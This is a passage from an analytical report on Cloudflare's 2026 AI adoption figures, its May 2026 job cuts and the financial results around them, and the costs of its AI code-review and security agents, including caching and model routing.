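IsDown's *Cloudflare Outage History* goes back further, listing 3,096 outages since March 2020. Of these, 724 fell in the 12 months to about the middle of 2026, or 60 a month, compared with about 38 a month before that. The increase could mean that Cloudflare became less reliable, but the company also launched many products in those six years, which gave it more services that could fail and appear on the status page. It may also have become more willing to report small problems. IsDown's 60 a month can't be compared with Pingoru's 90 because the two companies count differently.

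Cloudflare has not publicly blamed AI-written code for any of these failures. This is weak evidence that such code is safe, since incident reports usually describe the fault in the code but not whether a person or an agent wrote it. Some incidents have no published explanation. For example, outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues* (2026) recorded a partial outage on 26 November 2026 of the controls that customers use to manage their accounts, but gave no cause.

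Outages have also become a less useful measure of Cloudflare's code quality. The company now releases most configuration changes gradually and automatically reverses those that cause trouble, so customers could notice fewer failures even if engineers merged more faulty changes.

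## How 93% compares with other companies

Cloudflare's 93% was about average in the spring of 2026, at least among companies that track how their engineers use AI. *AI Impact Report* (Reock, 2026) also put adoption at 93% across more than 400 companies by 15 April, five days before Cloudflare published its figure. Reock is deputy chief technology officer of DX, which sells software for measuring engineering teams' work. Other companies have announced percentages that sound similar but measure something else.

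### Four measures of AI use

- **Adoption** is the share of people who used an AI tool at least once in a given period. The 93% is a figure of this kind.
- **Frequency** is how often they use one, for example the share who do so every day.
- **Code share** is the proportion of new code that AI wrote.
- **Task share** is the proportion of whole tasks that AI completed, with a person only setting the task and checking the result.

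Suppose a team of ten engineers adds 10,000 lines of code in a month, 1,000 each. Nine of them use an AI tool at least once, so adoption is 90%. One of the nine works with an agent every day, and AI writes 600 of her lines. The other eight mostly ask questions, and each keeps 50 lines that AI wrote. In total, AI wrote 1,000 of the team's 10,000 lines, a code share of 10%. If two of the other eight also use a tool every day, daily use is 30%. If the agent completed one of the team's 50 tasks, the task share is 2%.

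If AI wrote 800 lines for each of the nine the following month, the share of code written by AI would rise to 72%, but adoption would still be 90%.

Something similar happened at DX's customers between the first and second quarters of 2026. Reock's full report, *AI-assisted engineering* (2026), gives a code share of 27.4% and adoption of 93% for the first quarter. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) gives a code share of 52.7% and adoption still "above 90%" for the second. Part of the increase may come from a change in the sample or method, because the later report puts the first-quarter code share at 34%. Even so, a rise from 34% to 52.7% is large, and an adoption figure would not have shown it.

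### What other companies and surveys reported

Most adoption figures come from surveys. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received 30,903 responses to its *Developer Survey 2026*. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) reports how many of the respondents use AI at work, and Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) covers a separate survey from April. Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025) summarises the 2025 survey by DORA, a Google Cloud research programme. Digital Applied (2026) reports a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Kapani's *You bought the AI tool. Are your engineers using it?* (2026) and Mascellino's *AI Coding Adoption Hits 97% but Governance Lags Behind* (2026) are news articles that give further figures.

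Most figures for the share of code generated by AI come from companies' own statements. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave a figure on 22 April, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an estimate closer to task share in a September post, then gave a figure for code share in an October securities filing.

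| Date | Wording | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | "AI adoption among software development professionals has surged to 90%" | Adoption | Google |
| January 2026 | 90% "regularly use at least one AI tool at work for coding" | Adoption, regular use | Digital Applied |
| April 2026 | "Industry-wide AI adoption increases to 93%" | Adoption | Reock |
| April 2026 | "93% of Cloudflare's R&D organization" | Adoption | Thakur and colleagues |
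| June 2026 | "AI Coding Adoption Hits 97%" | Adoption, by team | Mascellino |
| July 2026 | Indeed used training to "increase AI adoption from 25% to 97%" | Adoption | DX |
| October 2026 | 83% "use at least one AI tool in their work" | Adoption | Ardan Labs |
| April 2026 | 37% chose "I use AI agents at work daily" | Frequency | Stack Overflow |
| September 2026 | "Claude Code leads adoption at 78%", with daily use at 50% | Adoption and frequency | Kapani |
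| April 2026 | "AI Generated 75% of Its New Code" (Google) | Code share | EconoTimes |
| April to June 2026 | "52.7% of code is now AI-authored" | Code share | DX |
| September 2026 | Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions | Code share | Anthropic's October filing |
| August 2026 | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work | Close to task share | Anthropic's September post |

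### Comparing adoption with adoption

Cloudflare's 93% is well above the closer of two comparable figures from the JetBrains survey. That figure is the 74% of developers who had adopted a specialised tool such as a coding assistant or agent, according to Digital Applied. It is the closer comparison because Cloudflare's count covers coding tools like OpenCode and Windsurf, while the survey's other figure, 90%, includes people who use a general chatbot for coding.

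A company like Cloudflare can easily exceed the usage rate in a survey of individual developers, though, because it provides AI tools and pays for their use. Some survey respondents work for employers that provide no AI tools, and others have no employer. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 10.5% of those who answered the question about company size were freelancers or worked alone. DX's customers are a fairer comparison because they are also companies, and most presumably provide AI tools. They may be somewhat ahead of the industry, since DX acknowledges that its sample leans towards companies that have invested in measuring developer productivity.

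The two 93% figures still don't measure quite the same thing. The periods are similar. DX's lightest category of user is monthly, so its figure probably includes people who used a tool once in a month, and Thakur and colleagues say Cloudflare's figure covers the last 30 days. But DX reports on developers, while Cloudflare's research and development organization probably includes managers and designers, who have less reason to use a coding tool, so adoption among Cloudflare's developers alone may have been slightly above 93%.

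Reock found higher adoption at traditional enterprises, such as retailers and manufacturers, than at technology companies, so a high figure was not a sign of an especially advanced technology company. Reock also found higher adoption at large companies than at small ones.

The 97% in Mascellino's headline is a share of development teams, which is easy to mistake for a share of developers. If a team counts as soon as one member uses an assistant, ten teams of ten could reach 100% with only 10 users among 100 people. The job-search company Indeed is a better match for the 97% that Prince reported at Cloudflare in May, since both companies describe adoption among their own staff.

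Adoption has been rising for years, so the date of each figure matters. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) puts adoption at 44% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The rise to 83% in 2026 is less certain because the survey question changed. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), Stack Overflow used to ask about AI in the "development process" and now asks about AI at work, with a list of tools to tick. Respondents also choose to take part, and Stack Overflow finds most of them through its own website, blog and email list.

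### Daily use

Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents who used coding assistants or agents did so every day. If the same were true of everyone who used any AI tool, about 61% of all respondents would be daily users. The real share is probably lower, since people who only use a chatbot may well use it less often.

Daily use of AI agents is a much stricter test than Cloudflare's 93%, which counts staff who use AI coding tools, and a smaller share of developers met it. In April 2026, 40% of developers told Stack Overflow that they used agents at work every day. Among respondents of all occupations, the share had risen from 14% in 2025 to 37%.

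If Cloudflare's users were like the coding-tool users in the 2026 survey, 73% of them, or 68% of the research and development organization, would use the tools daily. The true share could be higher, because Cloudflare had connected its agents to so many internal systems, or lower, because the survey took place later in the year. DX advises companies to compare daily with weekly users, and says that having many weekly but few daily users suggests people are still experimenting.

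Stack Overflow itself mixed up two of these measures. The survey's overview says that 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day, which is unlikely if only 83% used it at all. The 80% appears to cover only daily users. Of those, 26% spent one to two hours a day with AI, 24% spent two to four hours, and 31% spent four hours or more, a total of 81%.

### Code written and work led by AI

Two days after Cloudflare's post, Google reported that AI produced 75% of its new code, up from half the previous autumn, with engineers still having to approve it. That gave a much clearer idea of how Google's engineers worked than Cloudflare's 93% gave of its own staff. Cloudflare hasn't published the share of its code written by AI, so outsiders can't tell whether it was ahead of Google or far behind.

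The share of code written by AI is hard to compare across companies, even when they publish it. If AI drafts a 100-line function and an engineer rewrites 60 of the lines, one company might count 40 lines as AI-written and another all 100. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, asked 1,149 technology professionals what share of code AI had "generated or significantly assisted", and their average estimate for 2025 was 42%, EconoTimes reports. That wording would probably cover all 100 lines. Askayo (2026) reports in *The Hype Meets the Data* that 7,258 web developers put the share at 56% in 2026, up from 28% a year earlier. All these figures are people's own estimates, whereas a company can check its code records.

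Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, but Anthropic estimates that it led only 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. In the rest, people presumably decided what to try and what to do next, even when Claude wrote nearly all the code. The share of work Claude led was under 1% in February, so this gap may not last. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. Claude worked under human supervision, so "led" does not mean that it finished the work alone.

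By the end of 2026, adoption had become the least informative of the four measures because most companies in DX's sample were above 90% and so differed little on it.

### Cloudflare's 60% across all staff

Cloudflare's company-wide figure of 60% was probably more unusual than the 93%, because most companies have little reason to give a coding agent to their accountants or salespeople. There is much less to compare it with, though, since surveys like Stack Overflow's and DORA's cover people who work in software. If only Cloudflare's research and development staff had used these tools, and there were about 2,000 of them, the company-wide share would have been about 30%, half of what it reported.

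Reock found that designers and product managers at other companies were also contributing more code than before. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 50% of senior executives used agents daily, compared with 40% of developers, though executives who answer a programming site's survey are not very typical of executives in general.

The 60% is unusual mainly because it refers to coding tools. Many office workers elsewhere use a chatbot to summarise documents or draft messages, and Cloudflare's staff could do the same work in OpenCode. A company that gave everyone a chatbot might report an equal or higher share without anyone calling it adoption of coding tools. Finding out how far ahead Cloudflare's other departments were would require comparing the tasks people did.

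### Pressure to use the tools

High adoption may reflect pressure from managers rather than how useful staff find AI. Some companies have applied this pressure openly. Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online-shop platform Shopify, told staff in an April 2025 memo that using AI was now a basic expectation and that performance reviews would include questions about it. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said on the podcast *Cheeky Pint* in August 2025 that he had given engineers until the end of the week to start using the company's AI coding tools. He fired some who had no good reason for not doing so.

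Armstrong's order required engineers only to start using the tools, not to use them every day. Such a rule can push adoption close to 100% without changing much about how people work, so a company could report a figure like Cloudflare's within a week.

Indeed reached 97% in a different way. It created a self-paced course for engineers and asked their managers to encourage them to finish it. Michael Redding of Indeed told DX that "we never set a mandate that said you must use AI", but the company did suggest a target for the training. An engineer whose manager keeps asking about the course may not feel entirely free to skip it. Still, Indeed's experience makes it believable that a company can get above 90% without threatening anyone.

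Staff can also inflate their use. If managers rank people by how many tokens they use, an engineer can have an agent reread a large repository and throw away the results. This would raise Cloudflare's totals for requests and tokens but not the 93%, because each person counts once however much they use the tools.

Cloudflare's usage figures don't show whether it required anyone to use a coding tool. It made AI code review compulsory in its standard pipeline, but the reviewer starts automatically, so this is little evidence of whether engineers chose to use agents for their own work. The 7% of research and development staff who had not used the tools are some evidence against a strictly enforced rule. In an organization of 2,000, they would be 140 people, probably more than extended leave alone could explain. The figures are also consistent with softer pressure, such as a manager's questions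 or a sense that everyone else was using AI.

Fear of losing their jobs could also have put pressure on staff, but the announcement of the May job cuts can't explain either figure. Cloudflare had published the 93% figure 17 days earlier, and Prince gave the 97% figure on the day of the announcement.

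## The job cuts of May 2026

On 7 May 2026, 17 days after the April report, Prince and Zatlyn told Cloudflare's staff by email that the company would cut more than 1,100 jobs, about one in five of the roughly 5,500 it had at the end of March. The founders promised every employee a second email within the hour to explain what the decision meant for them. That same day, Cloudflare reported record quarterly revenue of $639.8 million, 34% more than a year earlier.

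Departing employees would receive the equivalent of their full base pay until the end of 2026, and those in the United States would keep healthcare support until then. Cloudflare pays its staff partly in shares, which they receive in stages. It let departing employees keep receiving shares until 15 August and waived the rule that new employees must stay a year before they get any.

Cloudflare (2026) expected the cuts to cost $140 million to $150 million, including $105 million to $110 million in cash, mostly for notice periods, severance and benefits. The rest was the value of the shares. By August the company had raised its estimate for the year to about $165 million, according to StatementDog's *Cloudflare, Inc. (NET) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript and summary of that month's earnings call.

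The Stack's *Cloudflare cuts 1100 jobs, cites 600% increase in AI use* (2026) reported that Cloudflare's share price fell 13% after the market closed, and SecurityWeek's *Cloudflare Lays Off 1,100 Employees in AI-Driven Restructuring* (2026) later put the fall at more than 20%. On the same day as the job cuts, Cloudflare also forecast revenue of $664 million to $665 million for the next quarter, which was lower than analysts had expected (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The forecast and the cuts are hard to separate, because Seifert told analysts he had tried to allow for the risks of the cuts in his forecasts. Revenue for the quarter came to $696.1 million, so he had been too cautious.

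### The founders' explanation

Prince and Zatlyn wrote that Cloudflare's use of AI had risen by more than 600% in three months and that the way the company worked had "fundamentally changed", so they were redesigning its teams and roles for the "agentic AI era". They denied that the cuts were a cost-cutting exercise or a judgement on anyone's performance. They preferred one large cut to a series of small ones, which would have left people worrying about their jobs for months. They said they didn't want to make another "for the foreseeable future".

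Matthew Hedberg, an analyst at RBC Capital Markets, asked on Cloudflare's earnings call why the company was cutting jobs after such a strong quarter. "Just because you're fit doesn't mean you can't get fitter," Prince answered. He said that AI had greatly increased the productivity of people who write code and people who talk to customers, and that many of the employees who supported them were in roles Cloudflare would no longer need.

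Seifert said Cloudflare had cut very few of the salespeople who have their own sales targets. Each of them would have fewer support staff, and the company would spend the savings on more salespeople. For example, suppose a sales office has ten salespeople and ten support staff, all on the same pay. If each support worker can now serve two salespeople, the same budget pays for about 13 salespeople and seven support staff.

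The founders could therefore cut 1,100 jobs and still deny that they were cutting costs. But the expected cash cost of about $98,000 per person for not quite eight months suggests annual pay and benefits of about $150,000 each, or $165 million for all 1,100 people. That is about 40% of the adjusted operating profit Cloudflare was then forecasting for 2026. The company would save little of it before 2027, because it was paying the departing employees until December.

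### Builders, sellers and measurers

Prince soon added, in a post on X quoted by The Stack, that AI had streamlined many back-office roles and that the cuts had affected "very few engineers or customer-facing sales people". In *How I Choose Which Cloudflare Employees to Replace With AI*, a Wall Street Journal article of 20 May, Prince (2026) then divided a company's staff into three groups. Builders make the product, sellers sell it, and measurers keep track of what everyone else is doing. He based the groups on Peter Drucker's 1954 book *The Practice of Management*.

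HR Reporter's *‘Who did I decide to replace with AI?’* lists internal audit, finance, legal, compliance and middle management among the measurers. "The vast majority of those we laid off last week were measurers," Prince wrote. According to The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO Prince says builders and sellers are safe*, Cloudflare removed middle managers because AI lets each remaining manager look after more people. It also merged its operations staff into one group for the whole business, automated more of its finance work, and made significant cuts in marketing.

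Prince argued that builders would not lose their jobs to AI, because a company whose engineers become ten times more productive should hire as many as it can. He considered sellers safe because people still control budgets and prefer to buy from other people. But he believed AI could now measure an organization in more detail than even the best employees can.

A company could reasonably respond to equal gains from AI in finance and engineering by cutting the finance department and expanding engineering. A finance department has to close the accounts four times a year however fast it works, so if AI halves the work, the company needs fewer accountants. The same gain in engineering lets the company build products it would otherwise have postponed.

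However, the groups don't explain the cuts very well. Drucker's book names marketing and innovation as the two basic functions of a business, yet marketing was one of the departments Prince cut most, saying it "was teeming with measurers". He didn't publish the number of people cut in each department or say how he decided that a marketer was a measurer, so "measurer" could mean anyone whose job he thought Cloudflare could do without.

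AI's capabilities don't explain the choice either. In *Cloudflare posted record revenue, then cut 20% of its workforce*, Angelo (2026) describes Anthropic research that found AI was theoretically capable of most tasks in finance, legal and management jobs, as well as in engineering and sales.

### From more AI use to fewer jobs

The founders' case for the cuts rests on three claims:

1. Cloudflare's staff use AI far more than before.
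2. As a result, each person gets more done.
3. The company therefore needs fewer people in support roles.

An increase of more than 600% means that AI use rose to over seven times its earlier level, but it doesn't measure how much more work got done. Prince and Zatlyn didn't say whether they were counting requests, tokens, sessions or spending. If an agent makes 70 requests for a job that used to take ten, use rises sevenfold while output stays the same.

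Automatic systems probably also contributed to the increase. The AI code reviewer's published data begin in March, and by mid-April it made roughly 27% of the requests through AI Gateway. If it made none in early February and 27% in May, a sevenfold rise in total requests would mean about a fivefold rise in requests from other sources. That is still a very large increase, so the claim that staff were using AI far more is credible.

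The evidence that people got more done comes mainly from engineering, where merge requests rose by 55%. On the May call, Prince also said that sales productivity had risen year over year for nine straight quarters. That improvement began in early 2024, almost two years before November 2025, when he says AI began to make a large difference at Cloudflare. Something else must have started it, though AI may have helped later.

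Cloudflare has published almost nothing about AI use in the departments that lost the most people. Prince told investors that employees outside product and engineering ran "thousands of AI sessions each day". If research and development had about 2,000 people, some 3,500 employees worked elsewhere, and even 10,000 sessions a day would average fewer than three per person. The April figures suggest that about 44% of staff outside research and development had used an AI coding tool. Some of the rest may have used other kinds of AI, but Cloudflare hasn't said how many did or what the AI did for them.

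The 97% adoption figure that Prince quoted on the day of the cuts covers research and development staff, most of whom kept their jobs. If nearly all the 1,100 job cuts were outside research and development, about 31% of staff in the other departments lost their jobs. The share was higher among support staff, because Cloudflare also kept most of its salespeople. High adoption among engineers is little help in judging whether an auditor's job had become unnecessary.

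Prince has given two reasons why Cloudflare needed fewer support staff. One, which he gave on the earnings call, is that productive engineers and salespeople no longer needed so many people supporting them. This might be true of the assistants who prepare salespeople's quotes, if an AI agent now does it in a minute. But engineers who finish more products also create work for other departments, which must price each product, advertise it, and check that it complies with the law. Cloudflare has published no figures that show which effect was larger.

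In the Wall Street Journal, Prince argued instead that AI could do the measuring. The best evidence is the AI code reviewer, which checks code changes against the company's rules, much as an auditor checks accounts against accounting standards. It completed 131,246 reviews in a month, so AI can do some measuring at scale. But Cloudflare still wanted human reviewers, and it hasn't published how often the system is wrong. The reviewer also mainly saves time for engineers, who kept their jobs.

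Some of the changes Prince describes would also account for only a small part of the cuts. For example, if the 4,400 people left after the cuts had one manager for every eight people, there would be 550 managers. If AI let each manager look after 12 people, Cloudflare would need about 367. That big change in how managers work would remove only about 183 jobs, a sixth of the number cut.

### Overstaffing and pressure on margins

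Critics of such cuts often use the term "AI-washing" for blaming AI for job cuts that a company would have made anyway. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, made this argument on the podcast *20VC*. "Essentially, every large company is overstaffed," he said, many of them by 75%, and AI now gave them all a "silver bullet excuse". He offered no evidence for the 75% figure. Angelo quotes the remark in connection with Cloudflare, but Andreessen was talking about large companies in general.

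Jack Dorsey's payments company Block cut at least 40% of its staff in February 2026 and said that AI tools let smaller teams work in new ways. Dorsey later admitted that Block had hired too many people during the Covid pandemic, according to The Decoder. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas linked 49,135 US job cuts in the early months of 2026 to AI, nearly as many as in all of 2025, according to Angelo. Such counts rely on the reasons employers give, so they would be too high if companies blamed AI for cuts they made for other reasons.

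The Decoder argues that Cloudflare had also hired too many people. Its staff grew by 40% during 2024 and 2025, from 3,682 to 5,156, and the company acknowledged in its annual report that rapid growth had strained its management, administration and finances.

Neither fact proves that Cloudflare was overstaffed, and a strained administration could also mean that it had too few administrators. Revenue was growing by about a third a year. In the year before the cuts, operating expenses had fallen from 65% to 62% of revenue, and general and administrative expenses, which usually include finance and legal staff, had fallen from 11% to 10%.

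The other suspicion is that Cloudflare needed the money. It made an operating loss of $62 million in the first quarter. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of providing its services, had fallen from 75.9% to 71.2% in a year. The research firm Morningstar, which The Decoder cites, said Cloudflare was replacing salaries with spending on infrastructure to protect its profits.

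Part of the fall in gross margin came from the way Cloudflare records its costs. It counts the cost of serving free users as marketing. When those users start to pay, the same cost counts against gross margin instead. The adjusted operating margin, which includes both kinds of cost but excludes pay in shares, fell only from 11.7% to 11.4%. Cloudflare was therefore under less pressure than the gross margin suggests. But the lack of any improvement in the operating margin is surprising if many employees had really become 2, 10 or 100 times more productive since November.

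Adam Borg of the investment bank Stifel asked Prince whether the cuts were partly meant to offset the cost of AI tools. Prince said the company's AI costs had risen less than some other companies' had, but he didn't answer the question.

He also had a commercial reason to credit AI, because job cuts that seem to prove Cloudflare's AI products work are useful advertising for them. Cloudflare's staff run their agents through an internal system called Cloudflare OS. Prince said on the same call that many chief information officers had seen a demonstration and wanted it for their own companies, and that Cloudflare might sell more of its internal tools.

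When Angelo asked for comment, Cloudflare pointed to Prince's article and the founders' letter. Prince's main reply to the sceptics is that the company is still hiring. He wrote that it had a record number of open positions in areas that would help it grow, and he told investors he guessed it would have more employees in 2027 than at any point in 2026. A company that had too many people or too little money would be unlikely to plan to replace everyone it had cut within two years. The hiring plans are consistent with a change in the kinds of people Cloudflare employs, but they don't show that AI had taken over the work of those who left.

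### Hiring and results to December 2026

Cloudflare had about 4,700 employees at the end of June, some 800 fewer than in March. The drop is smaller than the number of jobs cut, which suggests that the company had already hired about 300 people or was still counting some of the people it had laid off. BNP Paribas counted 45% more Cloudflare engineers on LinkedIn after the cuts, which supports Prince's claim that he kept his engineers and wanted more. Cloudflare would have to grow by at least 17%, to more than 5,500 people, for his guess about 2027 to come true.

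The company's finances since the cuts look better or worse depending on the measure. The table shows four quarters. The operating loss includes pay in shares and one-off items such as severance, which adjusted operating profit leaves out. The net loss is the final result after tax and other items.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth in a year | Operating loss | Adjusted operating profit | Net loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
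| July to September 2025 | $562.0m | 31% | $37.5m | $85.9m | $1.3m |
| January to March 2026 | $639.8m | 34% | $62.0m | $73.1m | $22.9m |
| April to June 2026 | $696.1m | 36% | $205.7m | $96.1m | $170.0m |
| July to September 2026 | $782.5m | 39% | $67.9m | $137.1m | $34.1m |

The 2025 figures come from Cloudflare (2025), except the net loss, which comes from AP's *Cloudflare* (2025). Cloudflare (2026) reported the results for the second quarter of 2026. Most of that quarter's large loss came from severance. Quartr's *Cloudflare (NET) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) puts the charge for the cuts at $150.7 million. Without that charge, the net loss would have been a little under $20 million.

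dpa-AFX's *Cloudflare Q3 Loss Widens* (2026) reported that the third-quarter net loss grew from $1.3 million to $34.1 million in a year. Yet adjusted operating profit rose by 60%, according to Eastmoney's *Cloudflare第三季度总营收同比增长39%* (2026), which also gives the operating loss. The costs that the adjusted figure leaves out grew from about $123 million to $205 million. On the August estimate, only about $14 million of the cost of the job cuts was still to come, so most of the increase was probably share-based pay.

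MarketWatch credits Cloudflare with reducing its costs, because adjusted operating expenses fell to 55% of revenue, from just over 60% a year earlier. But the expenses themselves rose from about $340 million to $430 million. They were also higher than the $393 million of the quarter before the cuts, although the departures should by then have been saving about $40 million a quarter. Cloudflare evidently spent those savings, and more, on other things. This is good evidence for the founders' claim that they weren't trying to shrink the company's budget. Some of the money may have gone to AI or infrastructure instead of new staff, as Morningstar expected.

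Prince called it "Cloudflare's best quarter ever", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cloudflare hits $782M revenue with fastest growth in nearly four years* (2026). He cited rising demand from large companies, while MarketWatch cited sales of protection against AI-driven attacks.

Such results show that Cloudflare could keep growing without the 1,100 people, at least for two quarters. But growth was already speeding up in 2025, before the cuts. By the end of March, customers had also signed contracts worth about $1.6 billion over the following 12 months. If that revenue arrived evenly, it made up about 55% of Cloudflare's total revenue in the next two quarters. Marketing cuts would mostly affect contracts not yet signed, and an error that a laid-off auditor would have caught may take years to be discovered.

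Revenue would also look much the same whatever had happened to the laid-off employees' work. AI may be doing it, as Prince believes, the remaining staff may be working longer hours to cover it, or nobody may be doing it because it was never needed, as Andreessen would expect. To show which explanation is right, Cloudflare would have to show how a particular job has changed. For example, it could report how long its finance staff take to close the quarterly accounts, how much of that work agents do, and how many errors the auditors find.

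Cloudflare's hiring in 2027 will also help test Prince's account. If the company grows past 5,500 people by adding engineers and salespeople, that will fit what he said. If it starts hiring many accountants, marketers and middle managers again, AI probably hadn't replaced them.

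## What the tools cost, and how the costs were cut

Morningstar suspected that Cloudflare was replacing salaries with spending on infrastructure. Outsiders can't tell how much of that spending went on the company's own AI tools, because its posts about them give no total. The posts do include detailed costs for the AI code reviewer, an estimate for one security agent, and enough token counts for a rough idea of the other costs.

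### The price of a review in spring 2026

The reviewer's 131,246 runs between 10 March and 9 April cost an average of $1.19 each, or about $156,000 in all. At that rate, the reviewer would cost $1.9 million a year. The average merge request went through 2.7 reviews, which cost $3.25 in total. Half of the reviews cost less than $0.98, and 99% cost less than $4.45.

Cloudflare also gives averages for the three tiers that determine how many agents review a change. The last two columns below are calculated from these averages.

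| Tier | Reviews | Average cost | Total cost | Share of cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trivial | 24,529 | $0.20 | $4,900 | 3% |
| Lite | 27,558 | $0.67 | $18,500 | 12% |
| Full | 78,611 | $1.68 | $132,100 | 85% |

If every review had cost as much as a full one, the month's bill would have been about $220,000. The tiers saved at most $64,000, and probably less, since even seven agents would review a typo fix quickly.

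These prices are similar to those of Kilo's commercial code reviewer. When Kilo tested it on two changes to an open-source project, the most expensive review cost $1.34, for 598 lines with Claude Opus 4.6.

The reviewer is also cheap compared with engineers' time. If a member of the research and development staff costs about $200,000 a year, or $100 an hour, the reviewer covers its model costs of $3.25 per merge request by saving about two minutes of that person's time. But a single wrong finding could easily waste more time than that.

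### How prompt caching lowers the bill

Most of an agent's input is earlier conversation that the model has already processed. Workers AI keeps the results of this processing and processes only the new part, as Chen, Flansburg and colleagues explain in *Powering the agents*, the post that announced Kimi K2.5 on the service.

Suppose an agent's first request contains 20,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each of the next nine adds 1,000. The ten requests contain 245,000 input tokens in total, but only 29,000 of them are new. Intelligibberish's *Cloudflare Enters the Big Model Game* (2026) gives Kimi's prices on Workers AI as $0.60 per million input tokens and $0.10 per million cached ones. At those prices, the input would cost 14.7 cents without caching and 3.9 cents with it.

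The repeated text must match from the beginning. If the first line contains the current time, for example, nothing after it can come from the cache, so Cloudflare's reviewer starts every run with the same basic instructions. It also saves each merge request's description in one shared file, because copying the description into the prompts of seven agents would have multiplied its cost by seven.

The requests also have to reach a machine that holds the stored results. OpenCode attaches a label to each session so that Workers AI can send all of that session's requests to the same place. After the heaviest internal users adopted the label, the share of input that came from the cache rose from 60% to 80% at peak times, according to Cloudflare's *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*. At Kimi's prices, that would cut the cost of a million input tokens from 30 cents to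 20.

Cloudflare reported a cache hit rate of 85.7% for the reviewer. LiteLLM, which makes software for routing requests between models, lists Claude Sonnet 5 at $3 per million input tokens. Anthropic normally charges a tenth of the input price for cached text, so this hit rate seems to reduce the cost of a million input tokens from $3 to $0.69.

The 85.7% hit rate overstates the saving because it excludes text that the provider was storing for the first time. Anthropic charges 25% more than its normal price to store such text. With it included, the hit rate was a little over 70%.

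Cloudflare hasn't published a breakdown of the bill by type of token, so the estimate below combines its token counts with LiteLLM's prices for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 ($5 per million input tokens). These are successors to the Claude models the reviewer used in April. Output costs five times as much as input for both.

| Type of token | Tokens | Estimated cost | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New input, not stored | 1.7 billion | $6,800 | 4% |
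| New input, stored for reuse | 17.4 billion | $80,100 | 52% |
| Reused input | 74.4 billion | $27,500 | 18% |
| Output | 1.9 billion | $38,600 | 25% |

The total of $153,000 is 2% below the $156,000 calculated from the average review, so the assumed prices must be close to the ones Cloudflare used. More than half the money went on storing text for the first time, so even with a high cache hit rate, Cloudflare could still save a lot by storing less text or sharing more of it between agents.

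Without caching, the same work would have cost about $384,000, or $2.93 per review. By this calculation, caching saved $231,000 for the month, but Cloudflare puts its savings at "an estimated five figures", or less than $100,000. Cloudflare doesn't state the period for its estimate, which may cover only a week or two.

### Cheaper models for easier work

Cloudflare also saves money through routing, which means sending each piece of work to the cheapest model that can do it well enough. In April the reviewer assigned models by job. Only the coordinator ran on a top model, and it used a cheaper one for trivial changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex looked for bugs and security problems, and Kimi K2.5 checked documentation, releases and AGENTS.md files. Engineers could change any of these assignments from one central service without changing individual teams' pipelines.

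Kimi processed 11.7 billion input tokens in the month, far more than the other models' uncached input. Cloudflare writes that this cost "nothing", because Kimi runs on Workers AI. At the public prices, it would have cost about $7,800, which would raise the average cost of a review from $1.19 to $1.25. The same work would have cost about $39,000 on Sonnet without caching.

Cloudflare's largest published saving comes from an agent that checks its code for security problems and processes more than 7 billion tokens a day. Chen and colleagues estimate that the agent would cost $2.4 million a year on a mid-priced proprietary model and 77% less on Workers AI. That would bring the annual cost down to about $550,000, a saving of about $1.85 million. Intelligibberish mistakenly gives the saving as $2.4 million.

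Chen and colleagues call this estimate "rough math", but it fits public prices well. If 76% of the input came from the cache, 7 billion tokens a day would cost about $2.4 million a year at LiteLLM's price for Sonnet and $560,000 at Kimi's price on Workers AI. The 77% saving therefore seems to come from the difference between the two public prices, and an outside customer with the same workload might save about as much.

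Cloudflare's saving could be larger or smaller, since neither zero nor $550,000 is a measured cost. Cloudflare owns Workers AI, so it doesn't pay the listed price, but it does pay for the chips, the electricity and the engineers who keep the service running. The agent adds very little cost if the machines would otherwise stand idle, but if they are full, it uses capacity that Cloudflare could have sold to customers.

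The comparison also assumes the two models do the job equally well. Kimi found more than 15 confirmed problems in one codebase, but Chen and colleagues don't report how many a proprietary model found in the same code.

### A rough total

AI Gateway handled 241.37 billion tokens in a month, of which the reviewer used 24.77 billion. The reviewer's costs work out to $6.30 per million tokens. If staff's own use cost the same per token, the other 216.6 billion tokens would come to about $1.4 million a month, or $370 for each of the 3,683 users.

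The true figure could be much lower, because Cloudflare's two token totals for the reviewer differ by a factor of five. With the larger total, the price falls to $1.30 per million tokens and the cost of staff's own use to about $280,000 a month, or $77 per user. Adding the reviewer gives a yearly bill of between $5 million and $18 million at spring 2026 usage, excluding the security agent.

The people who lost their jobs in May probably cost about $165 million a year. Even the higher estimate of the AI bill, $18 million, is only about a ninth of that, so AI spending that spring can't explain the job cuts by itself. But use had just risen more than sevenfold in three months, and another rise like that would have brought the higher estimate close to the full amount saved by the cuts.

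### From adoption to cost control

In April Cloudflare presented its millions of requests and billions of tokens as achievements. On 5 June Cloudflare (2026) published a post titled *Your AI bill is out of control. Cloudflare can fix it now.* It describes companies that pushed staff to use AI as much as possible and put off dealing with the bill, and employees who picked the most powerful model for everything because nothing discouraged them.

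In the post, Cloudflare announced spending limits in AI Gateway. A company can set a budget in dollars for a person, a team or a model, by the day, week or month. When spending reaches the limit, AI Gateway either blocks further requests or sends them to a cheaper model. Cloudflare's examples include $500 a month for most employees and $2,000 for senior engineers. Both are above the higher estimate of its own average cost per user in April.

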